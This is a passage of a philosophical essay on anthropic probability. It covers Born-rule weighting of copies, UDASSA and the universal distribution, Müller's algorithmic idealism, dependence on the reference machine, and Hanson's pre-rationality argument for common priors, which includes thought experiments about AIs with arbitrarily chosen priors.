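To handle unequal amplitudes, they change the environment so that the heavier branch splits into parts with equal squared amplitudes. If "down" has twice the squared amplitude of "up", it splits into two parts that each have the same squared amplitude as "up". By the same kind of reasoning, the three parts are equally probable, so "down" has a probability of 2/3, as the Born rule requires.

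A branch-counter could reply that the principle assumes splitting a branch is irrelevant to which copy of you you are, when it seems relevant because it changes how many copies there are. But the branch-counter also has to explain why experiments match the Born rule, and nobody can test branch-counting without a precise way to count branches.

Carroll and Sebens extend the result to copies of you that may be on the same branch or on different ones. Each copy gets a weight equal to the squared amplitude of its branch, and

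P(you are copy i) = weight of copy i / total weight of all copies.

Suppose one branch has a squared amplitude of 1/3 and contains three copies of you, and another has a squared amplitude of 2/3 and contains one. The copies on the first branch have a total weight of 1, and the copy on the second has a weight of 2/3. Your probability of being on the first branch is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5.

Copies on the same branch get equal shares, as Elga's principle requires, but copies on different branches may get unequal shares even if they have the same evidence. If the whole quantum universe is one world, this violates even weak center indifference. The formula also favors branches with more copies, just as self-indication favors worlds with more observers. If a quantum coin toss determines how often Sleeping Beauty wakes, the one awakening after heads and the two after tails each have a weight of 1/2,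 so her credence in heads is 1/3.

In an inflating universe, a new pocket can form through a quantum event, so the formula depends on both the amplitude of a region with certain effective laws and the number of your copies in it. Carroll and Sebens acknowledge that it gives definite answers only for a finite number of observers, so eternal inflation still needs a measure. The formula also requires all the observers to belong to the same quantum state. A world with purely classical laws has no amplitudes, and two quantum worlds with different fundamental laws have separate states, with the squared amplitudes in each adding up to 1. Squared amplitudes therefore can't determine the relative probability of different fundamental laws.

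## Weighting each experience by the length of its shortest description

Observers under different fundamental laws may have no clock, unit of volume or quantum state in common. But if you could write down what each of them experiences at a given moment as a string of 0s and 1s, you could compare the strings by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one. One proposal uses this length to give every experience a prior probability, whatever the observer's body or physics.

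The proposal relies on the universal distribution, which grew out of work in the 1960s by Ray Solomonoff, Leonid Levin, Gregory Chaitin and others. Take a universal computer, an abstract machine that can imitate every other computer, and choose its input by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The universal distribution gives a string x the probability that the machine outputs x:

m(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output x.

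If only two programs output x, one 10 bits long and the other 12, then m(x) = 1/1,024 + 1/4,096, or about 0.0012. No program may be the beginning of another, so that the machine can detect where each one ends. This rule also keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. They add up to slightly less, because some inputs keep the machine running forever, but we can rescale them.

The length of the shortest program that outputs x is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, K(x), and m(x) is always within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)), so it favors strings with short descriptions. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) compares a million zeros and the first million binary digits of pi with a record of 1,000 coin tosses. A short program can print either of the long strings, but the record of coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so it is far less probable.

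Nobody can calculate m(x) exactly. You can improve an estimate by running more programs for longer, but you can't in general know how far off it still is, because a program that hasn't stopped yet may still print x.

### A draw from all observer-moments

The programmer Wei Dai applied this distribution to the question of who you are, on a mailing list in the late 1990s. Another member of the list, Hal Finney, later summarized the idea. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, combines the universal distribution with the "absolute self selection assumption", which tells you to regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. The combination is now known as UDASSA. In symbols,

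Pr(my present experience is x) = m(x) / (total m of all strings that encode an observer-moment).

Finney says informally that you are more likely to be an information object with a high "measure", or weight. He admits that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, and he restricts the comparison to objects about as complex as we are and of a similar kind. UDASSA therefore still needs a rule for which strings count as observer-moments. This rule doesn't affect the relative odds of two strings that both count, because both weights are divided by the same total.

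The computer scientist Paul Christiano later reached the same view, and in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* he credits Dai with the original idea. Most people who favor simple theories use simplicity to choose a universe and then need another rule for choosing an observer in it. Christiano instead applies the simplicity prior directly to experiences. He also suspects that the mathematical possibility of his thoughts is enough to make them conscious, and Finney assumes that only information objects exist. You can use m as an ur-prior without accepting either claim.

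### A program that builds a world and finds you in it

A complete list of what is going on in your brain might take 10¹⁵ bits. Finney suspects that much shorter programs can produce the same list. One part of such a program generates a universe from its laws and initial conditions, and the other finds an observer in that universe and outputs the observer's state. If the parts take U and L bits, the program contributes 2^(−(U + L)) to the weight of the experience.

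A commenter on Christiano's post objected that UDASSA should favor solipsism, because an experience alone contains less information than a universe plus a pointer. Christiano replied that UDASSA measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program, and that a program can be short even if it generates a great deal on the way to its output. Similarly, you can specify a long stretch of pi's digits more briefly by saying how to calculate pi and where to start than by listing the digits.

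This reply works only if it takes few bits to specify where the experience is in the generated world. In Borges's library, the rule that generates every possible book is very short, but specifying a book's location takes as many bits as writing out its text. Another commenter asks whether the mental state of Socrates really contains all of general relativity and quantum mechanics. If it doesn't, the shortest program for that mental state might generate a smaller and quite different world. The two-part structure is a plausible guess that nobody has proved.

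If the guess is right, we can compare observers by adding bits. The numbers in this table are invented:

| World | Bits to describe the world | Copies of the experience | Bits to locate each copy | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 300 | 1 | 100 | 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ |
| 1,024 duplicates, harder to locate | 300 | 1,024 | 110 | 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ |
| 1,024 duplicates, as easy to locate | 300 | 1,024 | 100 | 2⁻³⁹⁰ |
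| One creature in a grid of cells | 350 | 1 | 60 | 2⁻⁴¹⁰ |

In the second row, each of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) duplicates has a weight of 2⁻⁴¹⁰, so together they weigh 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, the same as the one person who needs 10 fewer bits. In the third row, the duplicates are no harder to find, so their number raises the total by a factor of 1,024, as it would under self-indication. The creature in the last row lives under unrelated laws, but its weight is on the same scale, and it is 1,024 times less probable than the person in the first row.

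The second row describes what happens when a universe grows and everything in it stays equally dense. If a universe has V locations, it takes about log₂ V bits to specify one of them. With N copies of your experience, the total weight is

2^(−U) × N/V.

Making the universe 1,024 times larger multiplies both N and V by 1,024 and changes nothing. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, attributes to Dai a similar formula, in which a universe contributes its own weight multiplied by the fraction of its resources that goes into the observer-moment. This resembles the rule that gives every location in a world an equal share of the probability, but here each program can define its own locations, so worlds with different laws don't need a common unit of volume.

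### Duplicates, infinite worlds and easily located beings

Suppose you wake in one of an infinite row of numbered rooms, each containing a duplicate of you. To find one duplicate, a program has to include a room number and mark where the number ends. One standard code uses 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits for each of rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits for each of rooms 4 to 7, and so on. Room 1 then gets half the total weight, rooms 2 and 3 get 1/8 each, and rooms 4 to 7 get 1/32 each. The weights of the groups add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

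This weighting avoids the problem Weatherson found with Morgan's infinitely many duplicates, who can't all have the same positive probability. It also greatly reduces the bias toward large populations. The first 1,023 rooms have 1,023/1,024 of the total weight, so finding that you exist favors the infinite row over a row of 1,023 rooms by a factor of only about 1.001.

This weighting gives perfect duplicates unequal probabilities, which violates even weak center indifference. If there are only three rooms, the code assigns a probability of 2/3 to your being in room 1. If all three duplicates bet on room 1 at even odds, two of them lose. Critics find it absurd that a shorter room number should make you more likely to be that room's occupant, when every occupant is equally real and has the same thoughts.

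Defenders of UDASSA can reply that the shortest real programs probably don't use door numbers, and that the penalty for being hard to find may be mild. But with infinitely many duplicates, the weights still have to shrink. The more slowly they shrink, the more a larger population counts, and the closer UDASSA comes to the Presumptuous Philosopher's view.

Any feature that shortens the directions to you raises your probability. Commenters on Christiano's post mention being the first conscious being, the most massive one, or the person nearest to a supermassive black hole. A landmark helps only if it is easy to describe, and "supermassive black hole" may take many bits to define.

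Christiano considers a simulated mind on a computer whose parts are two atoms thick. Splitting the computer into two layers, each one atom thick, produces two simulations. He predicts that, at least in some circumstances, the number of copies doubles but each becomes harder to specify, so the total weight stays the same. A mind on the thick computer would then count as much as two minds on thin ones. Dai doubts that we should accept this. He imagines offering a simulated person a choice between moving to a computer half as thick and letting a coin toss decide whether to shut her down. Both options halve her expected weight, but it seems strange to be indifferent between them. The result depends on how the program finds the mind. If the program locates the computer once and then follows it through time, thinning the parts makes little difference to the mind's weight.

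Finney lists several such predictions. For example, we should be surprised to find ourselves with miniaturized or greatly accelerated minds, unless such minds were numerous enough to compensate. If your mind ran 1,024 times as fast, each of your moments would last 1/1,024 as long and need about 10 more bits to locate. You would have 1,024 times as many moments, so your total weight per second would stay the same. Using dates in the program therefore weights observers' lives by physical time, not subjective time. This brings back the absurd result in Dorr's example of the undetectable field and the clock.

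Finney also predicts that there aren't vastly more aliens than humans, but this follows only if the program picks you from a list of all observers, which more aliens would make longer. If the program finds you by your coordinates instead, adding intelligent lizards around a distant star leaves those coordinates unchanged. As long as the lizards don't make the world's description longer, your experience is no evidence for or against them.

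Christiano says that description length also explains why you aren't a Boltzmann brain, but he gives no calculation. Dates might be coded like room numbers, with shorter descriptions for earlier ones. Brains that form in the very distant future would then get little weight, even if there are infinitely many of them. Dogramaci and colleagues considered a rule that favors the early universe and called it brute force. UDASSA might yield such a rule without a separate assumption, but only if the shortest programs count time from the beginning.

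### The shortest directions are unknown

Critics also complain that we have almost no idea what the shortest directions to an observer look like. Applying three kinds of directions to the Incubator, where a machine fills cell 1 if a fair coin lands tails and all 100 cells if it lands heads, shows how much this matters. Suppose the heads world and the tails world take the same number of bits to describe.

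| How the program finds you | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads after seeing "cell 1" |
|---|---|---|
| By a cell number that always takes 7 bits | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| By choosing evenly among the occupants | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| By a cell number in the code for the infinite row | about 2/3 | 1/2 |

The top row matches self-indication and the middle row matches self-sampling, so we can't tell which one UDASSA supports without knowing which directions are shortest. If one kind is 20 bits shorter than its rivals, its programs get about a million times as much weight and almost entirely determine the answer. Spreading your credence over different kinds of directions would mean guessing what the universal distribution implies, based on judgments you had before you adopted it.

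A related puzzle is why we are observers at all, since a program that copies data from one particle seems much easier to write than one that identifies a brain and extracts its experience. Finney's restriction to objects like us removes the particles from the comparison. But the program that finds you still needs some way to recognize an experience, which may take many bits.

Finney worries that the directions may be too long if the many-worlds interpretation is true. Its laws may be simple, but the directions also have to specify your branch. If 1,000 quantum events with two equally likely results shaped your life, this takes 1,000 bits. A theory on which each event has only one result, chosen truly at random, has to include the same 1,000 bits in its description of the world. But if a short formula with a 100-bit starting number happened to generate all the results, the description would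 be about 900 bits shorter. Finney reluctantly considers whether we might live in such a world, where a simple program produces the apparent randomness.

This overlooks how many people the branches contain. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ each, and 2¹⁰⁰ starting numbers with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ each, so the weights in each set add up to 1. If every history contains equally many observers and the remaining parts of the programs are equally long, a random observer-moment is as likely to come from the truly random world as from the one generated from a starting number. The universal distribution makes each particular random history improbable only in the sense that any particular long sequence of coin tosses is improbable.

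### From the present moment to the next one

Dai himself eventually gave up UDASSA in favor of choosing policies. One of his objections is that it gives you a probability for being at each observer-moment but doesn't tell you what to expect next. Suppose someone makes a copy of you, and later makes a copy of that copy. Should you expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2, because you had an even chance of being the original after the first copying, or 1/3, because three people exist at the end? UDASSA can give each of the three a weight, but it doesn't connect any of them to you as you are now. A strict follower would have to say that nothing counts as "remaining me", and that there are only separate moments with different weights.

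Müller's theory starts with the connection that UDASSA leaves out. In *Law without law*, an observer's state is a string x that contains all the information available to that observer, including unconscious memories. The next state adds one more bit, a, and the chance of each possibility is

P(a given x) = P(xa) / P(x).

Here P is a version of the universal distribution in which a string's probability is the chance that a random program's output begins with it. If programs whose output begins with x followed by 0 have three times the total weight of programs whose output begins with x followed by 1, the chance that the next bit after x is 0 is 3/4. Müller regards these as real chances, not degrees of belief. In his view, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too simple to have beliefs.

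The theory doesn't assume an external world, but Müller proves that observers will tend to see lasting regularities. Take any property of a string that a computer can check and that can always continue to hold. Some program prints an endless string that has the property at every step. If that program is 100 bits long, the probability that the property never fails is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The chances of failure at each step, given that the property has held so far, then add up to at most about 69 over infinitely many steps. These chances must eventually become tiny, so a regularity that has lasted long enough will probably continue.

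Unlike UDASSA, the theory addresses what someone about to be copied should expect to see. But in its working version, each new state contains all of the previous one, so observers can't forget anything. This version can't handle Sleeping Beauty's memory loss, which UDASSA can handle because it treats each awakening separately. Müller calls the postulates deficient because they rule out forgetting, and he has no settled way to repair them.

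Müller's talk *Algorithmic idealism* restated the theory in 2026. In this version, you are a "self-state" x that will become some longer state xy, with a probability that doesn't depend on which world, if any, contains you. Müller calls such a self an "unembedded pattern". He describes the model as incomplete because it leaves out forgetting. He also addresses why you should find yourself in an orderly world. If you start from the empty string, the probability that your experiences come to match those produced by a world W is at least 2^(−K(W)), where K(W) is the length of W's shortest description. A world here includes a rule for reading an observer's state from it, much like the second part of Finney's program.

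This gives simple worlds a minimum probability, but it doesn't determine the odds between them. A 300-bit world has a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰⁰ and a 310-bit world at least 2⁻³¹⁰, but the ratio of their actual probabilities could be quite different from 1,024.

Others have found the theory incomplete. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) objects that the theory seems to describe the observer from outside while leaving out whoever gives that description, and notes that it doesn't derive the known laws of motion. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) revises an earlier version that treated some proposed solutions as established results. It also withdraws claims about personal identity that the postulates don't support, and describes the approach as an active research program.

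### Which machine?

All of these weights depend on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Suppose machine A can imitate machine B after reading a translating program of c bits. Every program for B then works on A if you put the translating program in front of it, so

m(x on A) ≥ 2^(−c) × m(x on B).

If B needs d bits to imitate A, then m(x on A) is also at most 2^d times m(x on B). Switching from B to A can therefore reduce an experience's weight by a factor of up to 2^c or increase it by a factor of up to 2^d. The odds between two experiences can change by a factor of up to 2^(c + d), because one weight may rise while the other falls. If both translating programs are 100 bits long, a single weight can change by a factor of about 10³⁰, and the odds by about 10⁶⁰.

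*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. A string of a million random bits has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ on an ordinary machine. Another machine could be built to print this string if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the machine ignores the 1 and treats the rest as the ordinary machine would. This new machine is also universal, and it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2. If the random string is replaced with a full record of one alien's present experience, that experience outweighs all others combined. The standard theory gives no formal reason to prefer the ordinary machine.

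Excluding such machines as contrived requires a judgment about what is natural, which may depend on the physics you grew up with. Suppose that on a machine we find simple, our world takes 300 bits to describe and a world made of a grid of cells takes 400. Creatures in the grid might prefer a machine whose basic operations are the changes in their cells. On that machine, their world might take 300 bits and ours 400. If locating any observer within its world takes another 100 bits on either machine, we calculate that our experiences are 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as theirs, and they calculate the reverse. Given a machine, the universal distribution assigns probabilities to the experiences of both kinds of being, but each kind may have reason to choose a different machine.

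Finney hoped that one universal machine would eventually prove to be the obvious standard for measuring description length, though he admitted that this might sound unlikely. Christiano told a commenter that he had no idea how to choose a machine.

Müller tried to remove the choice of machine by averaging over machines. A contrived machine usually takes a long program to imitate, while the million-bit machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one. Müller therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. You feed random bits to a machine, and after each bit you move to whichever universal machine it is now imitating. If the walk spent a stable fraction of its time at each machine in the long run, those fractions could serve as weights, and contrived machines would get small ones.

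Müller proved that no such stable fractions exist for the set of all computers. The set contains an endless chain of universal machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain. If these probabilities were 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, their product would approach 1/2, and a walk that entered the chain at its first machine would have an even chance of never leaving it. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine imitates many slightly altered copies of itself.

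Stable fractions exist for some smaller sets of computers, but then you have to choose a set. For any set that works, you can get an equally good one by relabeling the outputs, so that every machine prints one string wherever it used to print another. Müller argues that any method of removing the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. This is a serious problem for a prior over observers, because the relabeling could swap the string that describes your experience with the string that describes an alien's, and the two would exchange probabilities.

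### Learning from one finite experience

The usual defense of the universal distribution is that the choice of machine stops mattering once you have enough data. Suppose your machine favors theory A over theory B by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Theory B predicts each of a series of readings with certainty, while theory A gives each reading a probability of 1/2. After 100 readings that match B's predictions, the odds are even, and after 110 they are 1,024 to 1 in favor of B.

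UDASSA considers only one observer-moment, but this defense still works if the readings are in your memory. They are then part of x, and a program based on the theory that can't predict them needs an extra bit for each one. Your memories can therefore correct for a poor choice of machine on many questions about the laws you live under.

But your data can't help you choose between two hypotheses that make your memories equally easy to produce. This may be the case for hypotheses about whether there are lizards around a distant star, how many duplicates you have, and which of them you are. Your data also can't correct the prior odds between your experience and an alien's, because those odds compare m for two different finite strings, and you have only ever had the data in one of them. More experience gives you a longer string, but an alien with an equally long life has a longer string too,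 and some universal machine still gives the alien's string more weight.

A translating program can greatly change an experience's weight even if it is tiny compared with a description of a whole brain. Probability halves with every added bit, so adding 10,000 bits to a 10¹⁵-bit string can change its weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, even though it lengthens the string by only one part in 100 billion.

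In *Law without law*, Müller accepts that there is no correct machine. He lets you choose any universal machine, requires you to keep it, and counts a result as a prediction of the theory only if it holds on every machine. The persistence of regularities passes this test because it concerns the long run, although on some machines a regularity must hold for longer before it is predicted to continue. A prior over who you are at this moment fails the test, because the choice of machine determines which of any two finite experiences is more probable. The theory therefore doesn't predict which of them you should have expected to have.

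### Worlds that no program can generate

A different problem arises for every reference machine of the usual kind. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A device that could do this is called a halting oracle. If a possible world's laws allow halting oracles, no program can generate that world in full. Finney reports an objection based on a thought experiment by Dai: the universal distribution gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so we shouldn't base a prior on it unless we are absolutely certain that they can't exist.

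Beings who live under such laws may still have finite experiences. If one of them has received a thousand answers from an oracle, some program can print her memories, so that string has positive weight. But all of that weight comes from programs that list the answers or produce them in some other computable way, and none comes from the world she lives in. A follower of UDASSA in her position would therefore remain certain that no oracle was responsible, however many correct answers she received.

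Giving the reference machine a halting oracle would produce a distribution that covers her world. But the same proof applies to this more powerful machine, which can't determine which programs that use its oracle will halt. Worlds with devices that can determine this would still get zero weight. A commenter on Christiano's post wanted a complexity-based measure that covers all of mathematics, but thought it seemed impossible.

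Müller points out that nobody has ever identified a physical system that computes something a Turing machine can't. This is good evidence about our own world, and it may be enough for predicting what we will see here. But a prior of zero treats the matter as settled before any evidence comes in. That seems as unreasonable as the certainty that the population is finite, which led Dorr and Arntzenius to reject permutation-invariance.

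## Whether all beings should start from the same prior

If humans and creatures in a grid of cells each favor a reference machine suited to their own world, they will disagree about whose experiences are more probable. One side may be mistaken, or it may be reasonable for beings with different bodies, or under different laws of physics, to start from different ur-priors. If everyone should start from the same ur-prior, any rational disagreement between them comes from what each has learned, including about who it is.

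Definitions of the ur-prior seem to differ on whether everyone should have the same one. Dogramaci and colleagues call it "the rational unconditional probability assignment", which suggests a single one for everybody. Thomas, in *Doomsday and objective chance*, describes it as an agent's own judgments about a priori probability and about what supports what, which could differ between agents.

### Why a common prior limits disagreement

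Economists usually assume that rational agents have a common prior, so any two agents with the same information have the same beliefs. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two people share a prior and their probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on.

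In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Cowen and Hanson explain the proof with a story about John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Suppose it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is five years old and Mary thinks it is three. In every possible state of the world where this is common knowledge, John has some good reason to say five, so he would still say five if he knew only that the world was in one of those states. Mary would likewise still say three. But they would then have the same information and the same prior, so they would have to give the same estimate.

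The usual argument for common priors is that beliefs should differ only because information differs. It would be disturbing, for example, if jurors' verdicts depended on personal traits unrelated to the evidence. By contrast, some people treat a prior like a utility function, which summarizes how an agent behaves and isn't open to criticism. Under this strongly subjective Bayesianism, a human and a lizard may start from different ur-priors, and the difference needs no explanation.

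Cowen and Hanson reply that evidence alone rarely settles a question, so if every prior is rational, almost every belief is too. If a person could even have a different prior each day, almost any series of contradictory statements would count as rational. Most people therefore require someone's earlier and later selves to share a prior. If the reason is that each self directly causes the next, the requirement also applies to parents and children, and so to all humans, who have common ancestors. It would not apply to creatures in a separate universe, who share no ancestors with us.

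Watching what agents do won't settle the matter either, because you can explain the same behavior with different priors or with different preferences. Someone who gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and cares equally about both makes the same choices as someone who gives each a probability of 0.5 but cares about them in the ratio 1.2 to 0.8.

### A shared prior that still permits disagreement

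Aumann's theorem is about priors over states of the world, but an ur-prior covers centers, and two people can share one of those and still disagree. Cowen and Hanson imagine that John believes, without evidence, that he reasons better than Mary. He admits that if he had been Mary, he would have believed the opposite. Mary's beliefs mirror his. With some invented numbers, one ur-prior can represent them both:

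| | I am John | I am Mary |
|---|---|---|
| John reasons better | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mary reasons better | 0.1 | 0.4 |

John and Mary each condition on who they are, and each becomes 80 percent confident of being the better reasoner. Each knows what the other thinks and why, and neither has any more evidence to share.

Cowen and Hanson object that such priors violate what they call indexical independence. How well John reasons may depend on his education and intelligence, but it shouldn't depend on whether John is you, so the odds in the two columns should be the same. Center indifference guarantees this by making every entry 0.25 when the two worlds are equally probable.

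More generally, suppose two people know who they are, have pooled everything they know about the world, and both exist in every world they still consider possible. Each person's odds between two worlds are the ratio of that person's shares of the ur-prior in those worlds. If people in the same world always have equal shares, the two get the same odds.

This also helps explain why the caller and the occupant of cell 1 in the Incubator disagreed about the coin. The caller was relying on the coin's chance. If the self-sampling ur-prior had counted him as an observer too, there would have been 101 observers after heads and two after tails. Both people would then have agreed on a credence of 2/103 in heads, but the caller's credence would no longer have matched the fair coin's chance of 1/2.

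Center bias gives deceived people less prior probability, so John and Mary can disagree even though they share an ur-prior and know that they do. Suppose exactly one of them is deceived, they have no evidence about which, and the discount factor for being deceived is 0.1. Each should then be 10 to 1 confident that the other is deceived.

### Where priors come from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors by asking how agents came to have their priors. In a later post on the same argument, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson imagines that somebody has just randomly altered your prior with a brain probe. If you found out, you would presumably want the old prior back. So it seems some origins should make you distrust a prior.

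Standard models can't express this thought. In them, each agent has the same prior in every possible state, so nobody can be unsure what anyone's prior is or how it arose. Hanson therefore builds a larger model around the standard one. A pre-state is a pair (ω, p), where ω is an ordinary state of the world and p = (p₁, …, p_N) lists the priors of all N agents. Each agent i has an imaginary earlier version, a pre-agent, who doesn't yet know which agents will get which priors. The pre-agent's probabilities over pre-states are called a pre-prior, q_i. The pre-rationality condition requires, for every ordinary event E,

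q_i(E given p₁, …, p_N) = p_i(E).

In other words, your prior should be what your pre-agent would believe after learning who got which prior. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

The main result follows from the form of the equation. The right side contains only your own prior, p_i. If you hold that fixed and change everyone else's priors, the left side can't change. Averaging over all the priors that the others might have had gives

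q_i(E given p_i) = p_i(E),

which is the same probability as before. So once your pre-agent knows your prior, other people's priors carry no further information about any event. Your own prior does carry information, because E has to be more probable in the situations where your prior favors it.

Hanson illustrates this with genes. Suppose that you and your sister could each inherit either a gene for optimism or a gene for pessimism, with equal chances and independently of each other. To add some numbers, let E be a prosperous decade, and suppose that optimists give it a prior of 60 percent and pessimists 40 percent. Pre-rationality then requires these probabilities for E:

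| Your gene | Your sister's gene | Your pre-prior | Your sister's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Optimism | 60% | 60% |
| Optimism | Pessimism | 60% | 40% |
| Pessimism | Optimism | 40% | 60% |
| Pessimism | Pessimism | 40% | 40% |

Your pre-agent has to think that your gene is linked to the economy and your sister's isn't. If it learned that the decade had been prosperous, it would become 60 percent confident that you had inherited optimism but stay at 50 percent about your sister. Your sister's pre-agent would have to think the reverse. Mendel's laws of inheritance apply equally to both siblings and don't link either gene to the economy. So if you accept those laws, you can't let your prior depend on which gene you got.

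Similarly, if E would be just as probable had you and another person swapped priors, both priors must give E the same probability. Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite. Neither can believe that their priors were equally likely to have been switched whatever the size of the universe. Each must believe that their own prior has a special origin that ties it to the truth, and that the other's doesn't.

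You learned about genetics during your life, so your pre-agent wouldn't have known about it. Hanson deals with this by adding background information B to both sides of the condition:

q_i(E given p₁, …, p_N and B) = p_i(E given B).

The condition restricts you only through priors you think you might have had. A pre-agent who is certain that you would get your actual prior can satisfy the condition without believing in any strange correlation between your prior and the world. Siblings can't easily claim such certainty about a trait they inherited by chance, but other agents may be able to.

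### Two AIs and a lottery ticket

One case from the debate over Hanson's paper involves a lottery whose prizes are kits for building an AI. Riana wins one and builds an AI that assigns every lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If the superstitious Sally had won it instead, she would have built an AI that assigned her own next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI knows all this and thinks Sally's AI would have been wrong.

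This seems sensible, but it violates pre-rationality if Riana's AI thinks it might have been the AI that Sally built. Pre-rationality would then require it to believe that if Sally had built it, her next ticket would have had a 1 in 10 chance of winning. Hanson accepts that anyone who thinks "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" fails the condition. He mainly wants to show that people who regard one another as sane shouldn't knowingly disagree. Requiring them to regard one another as sane is a large restriction when the agents are very different kinds of being, since each may regard the other's prior as crazy.

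Riana's AI could also reply that Sally's AI would have been a different machine. It would then assign zero probability to having had Sally's prior, and would easily meet the pre-rationality condition. So the AI can't use pre-rationality to work out which beings it might have been, since it has to decide that before it can apply the condition.

### The robot that can't correct itself

Wei Dai's objection to pre-rationality uses a robot that has no superstitious rival. Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes a programmer who flips a coin to decide whether the robot will give heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 on other flips. If the robot gets 2/3 and then learns how its prior was chosen, it sees no connection between the programmer's flip and any other. It therefore thinks heads would still have had a probability of 2/3 if the programmer had given it the other prior, but pre-rationality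 requires it to say 1/3 for that case.

The robot's beliefs obey the laws of probability, and ordinary updating won't make it pre-rational. If it conditions on the fact that the programmer gave it the 2/3 prior, its probability is still 2/3. Dai complains that Hanson defines pre-rationality without explaining how an agent that lacks it should acquire it.

Demski thinks both of them have a point. Something is wrong with the robot's position, even if the robot has no way to escape it. Demski imagines another robot whose beliefs are sometimes altered by cosmic rays. Its designers could choose its probabilities so that it repairs itself whenever it sees evidence of damage. But Dai's robot, unlike this one, has no earlier beliefs to return to.

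Demski also asks why a condition on pre-priors should persuade an agent that doesn't have one. One answer is that humans don't have explicit pre-priors either, yet many of us find the argument relevant. Demski compares pre-rationality to the Nash equilibrium in game theory, which economists defined long before they had good accounts of how players could reach one. On this view, Hanson doesn't have to supply a method for meeting the condition yet, but it would count against pre-rationality if nobody could ever find one.

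One possible method is averaging. Hanson suggests that pre-rationality may allow you to rely on the average attitudes of your species, but not on your individual variation from them. A reader of Demski's essay tests this with a case where everyone rolls a die at birth for each of many propositions and takes a tenth of the result as their prior. The priors range from 0.1 to 0.6 and average 0.35. Switching to 0.35 reduces the expected squared distance from the truth by about 0.03, whether the proposition is true (1) or false (0). This is because averaging removes the random variation, but it doesn't make the average itself well informed.

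It is even less clear how to average over all the beings you might have been. You would have to decide which beings to include and how much weight to give each, but a prior over observers was supposed to provide those weights.

Dai also objects that if you should correct a prior you got by chance, perhaps you should also correct preferences you got by chance, and then rational agents would all want the same things. Hanson replies that beliefs are about the world and shouldn't change when only you change, but that preferences are about you. This reply works well for beliefs about coins, but it is less clear that it works for a credence that you are human, because that is a belief about you.

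These disputes matter most for questions that evidence can't settle. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose drunk programmer set its level of optimism by hitting number keys at random. The AI learns well enough to predict the world accurately, so the setting distorts only its views about what it doesn't know. Evidence will probably never settle questions about who you might have been.

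### Sharing a prior without knowing which one

Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's theorem requires agents to share a prior and to have common knowledge of which prior it is.

In one of Lederman's examples, somebody picks a number from 1 to 6. An agent called Evens learns which pair the number is in (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6), and an agent called Odds learns which half it is in (1–3 or 4–6). Evens always has a prior of 1/6 for each number. Odds has the same prior if the number is 3 or less, but otherwise its prior is 4/9 for 5 and 1/9 for each of the other numbers.

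Evens always gives the claim that the number is even a probability of 1/2. Odds always gives it 1/3, because one of the three numbers from 1 to 3 is even, and because (1/9 + 1/9) / (6/9) is also 1/3. Both probabilities are therefore common knowledge. If the number is 1, the two agents disagree even though they have the same prior. Aumann's proof fails because Odds can't rule out 3, and if the number were 3, Evens couldn't rule out 4 and so wouldn't know that they shared a prior.

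Lederman gives another example, in which two agents have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is. They also have common knowledge that one of them gives a claim a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/2.

Lederman suggests that which prior is rational may depend on physical chances, and therefore on laws of physics that nobody can know a priori. If so, even fully rational agents might not always know which prior is the rational one. Perfectly rational beings under different laws could then have different priors, even if everyone within each world shared the same one.

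This suggestion conflicts with Hanson's pre-rationality condition. Suppose rational beings have the prior P_A if the laws are A and P_B if the laws are B. A pre-agent who learned that its prior was P_A could infer that the laws were A. Pre-rationality would then require P_A to give laws A a probability of 1, before any observation. Lederman's agents can avoid this because they may not know which prior they have. But then they can't work out their credences by conditioning their prior. They could average the candidate priors and condition the average, but if they used the same average whatever the laws were, their starting point would no longer depend on the laws.

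### Agents who exist only under some laws

Hanson's model has a finite set of states and a fixed list of agents, each with a prior in every state. But different laws of physics allow different agents. Suppose humans can exist only under laws A and grid creatures only under laws B. If we left a blank in the list of priors wherever an agent doesn't exist, the list would reveal the laws. Anyone who saw that humans had a prior would know that the laws were A, and the condition would again make humans certain of their laws from the start.

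We can avoid this by replacing the list with a rule that specifies which prior each kind of being has if it exists. You can know the rule without knowing which laws of physics hold. Your existence is then a separate piece of evidence, and its strength depends on how much probability null centers have in each world.

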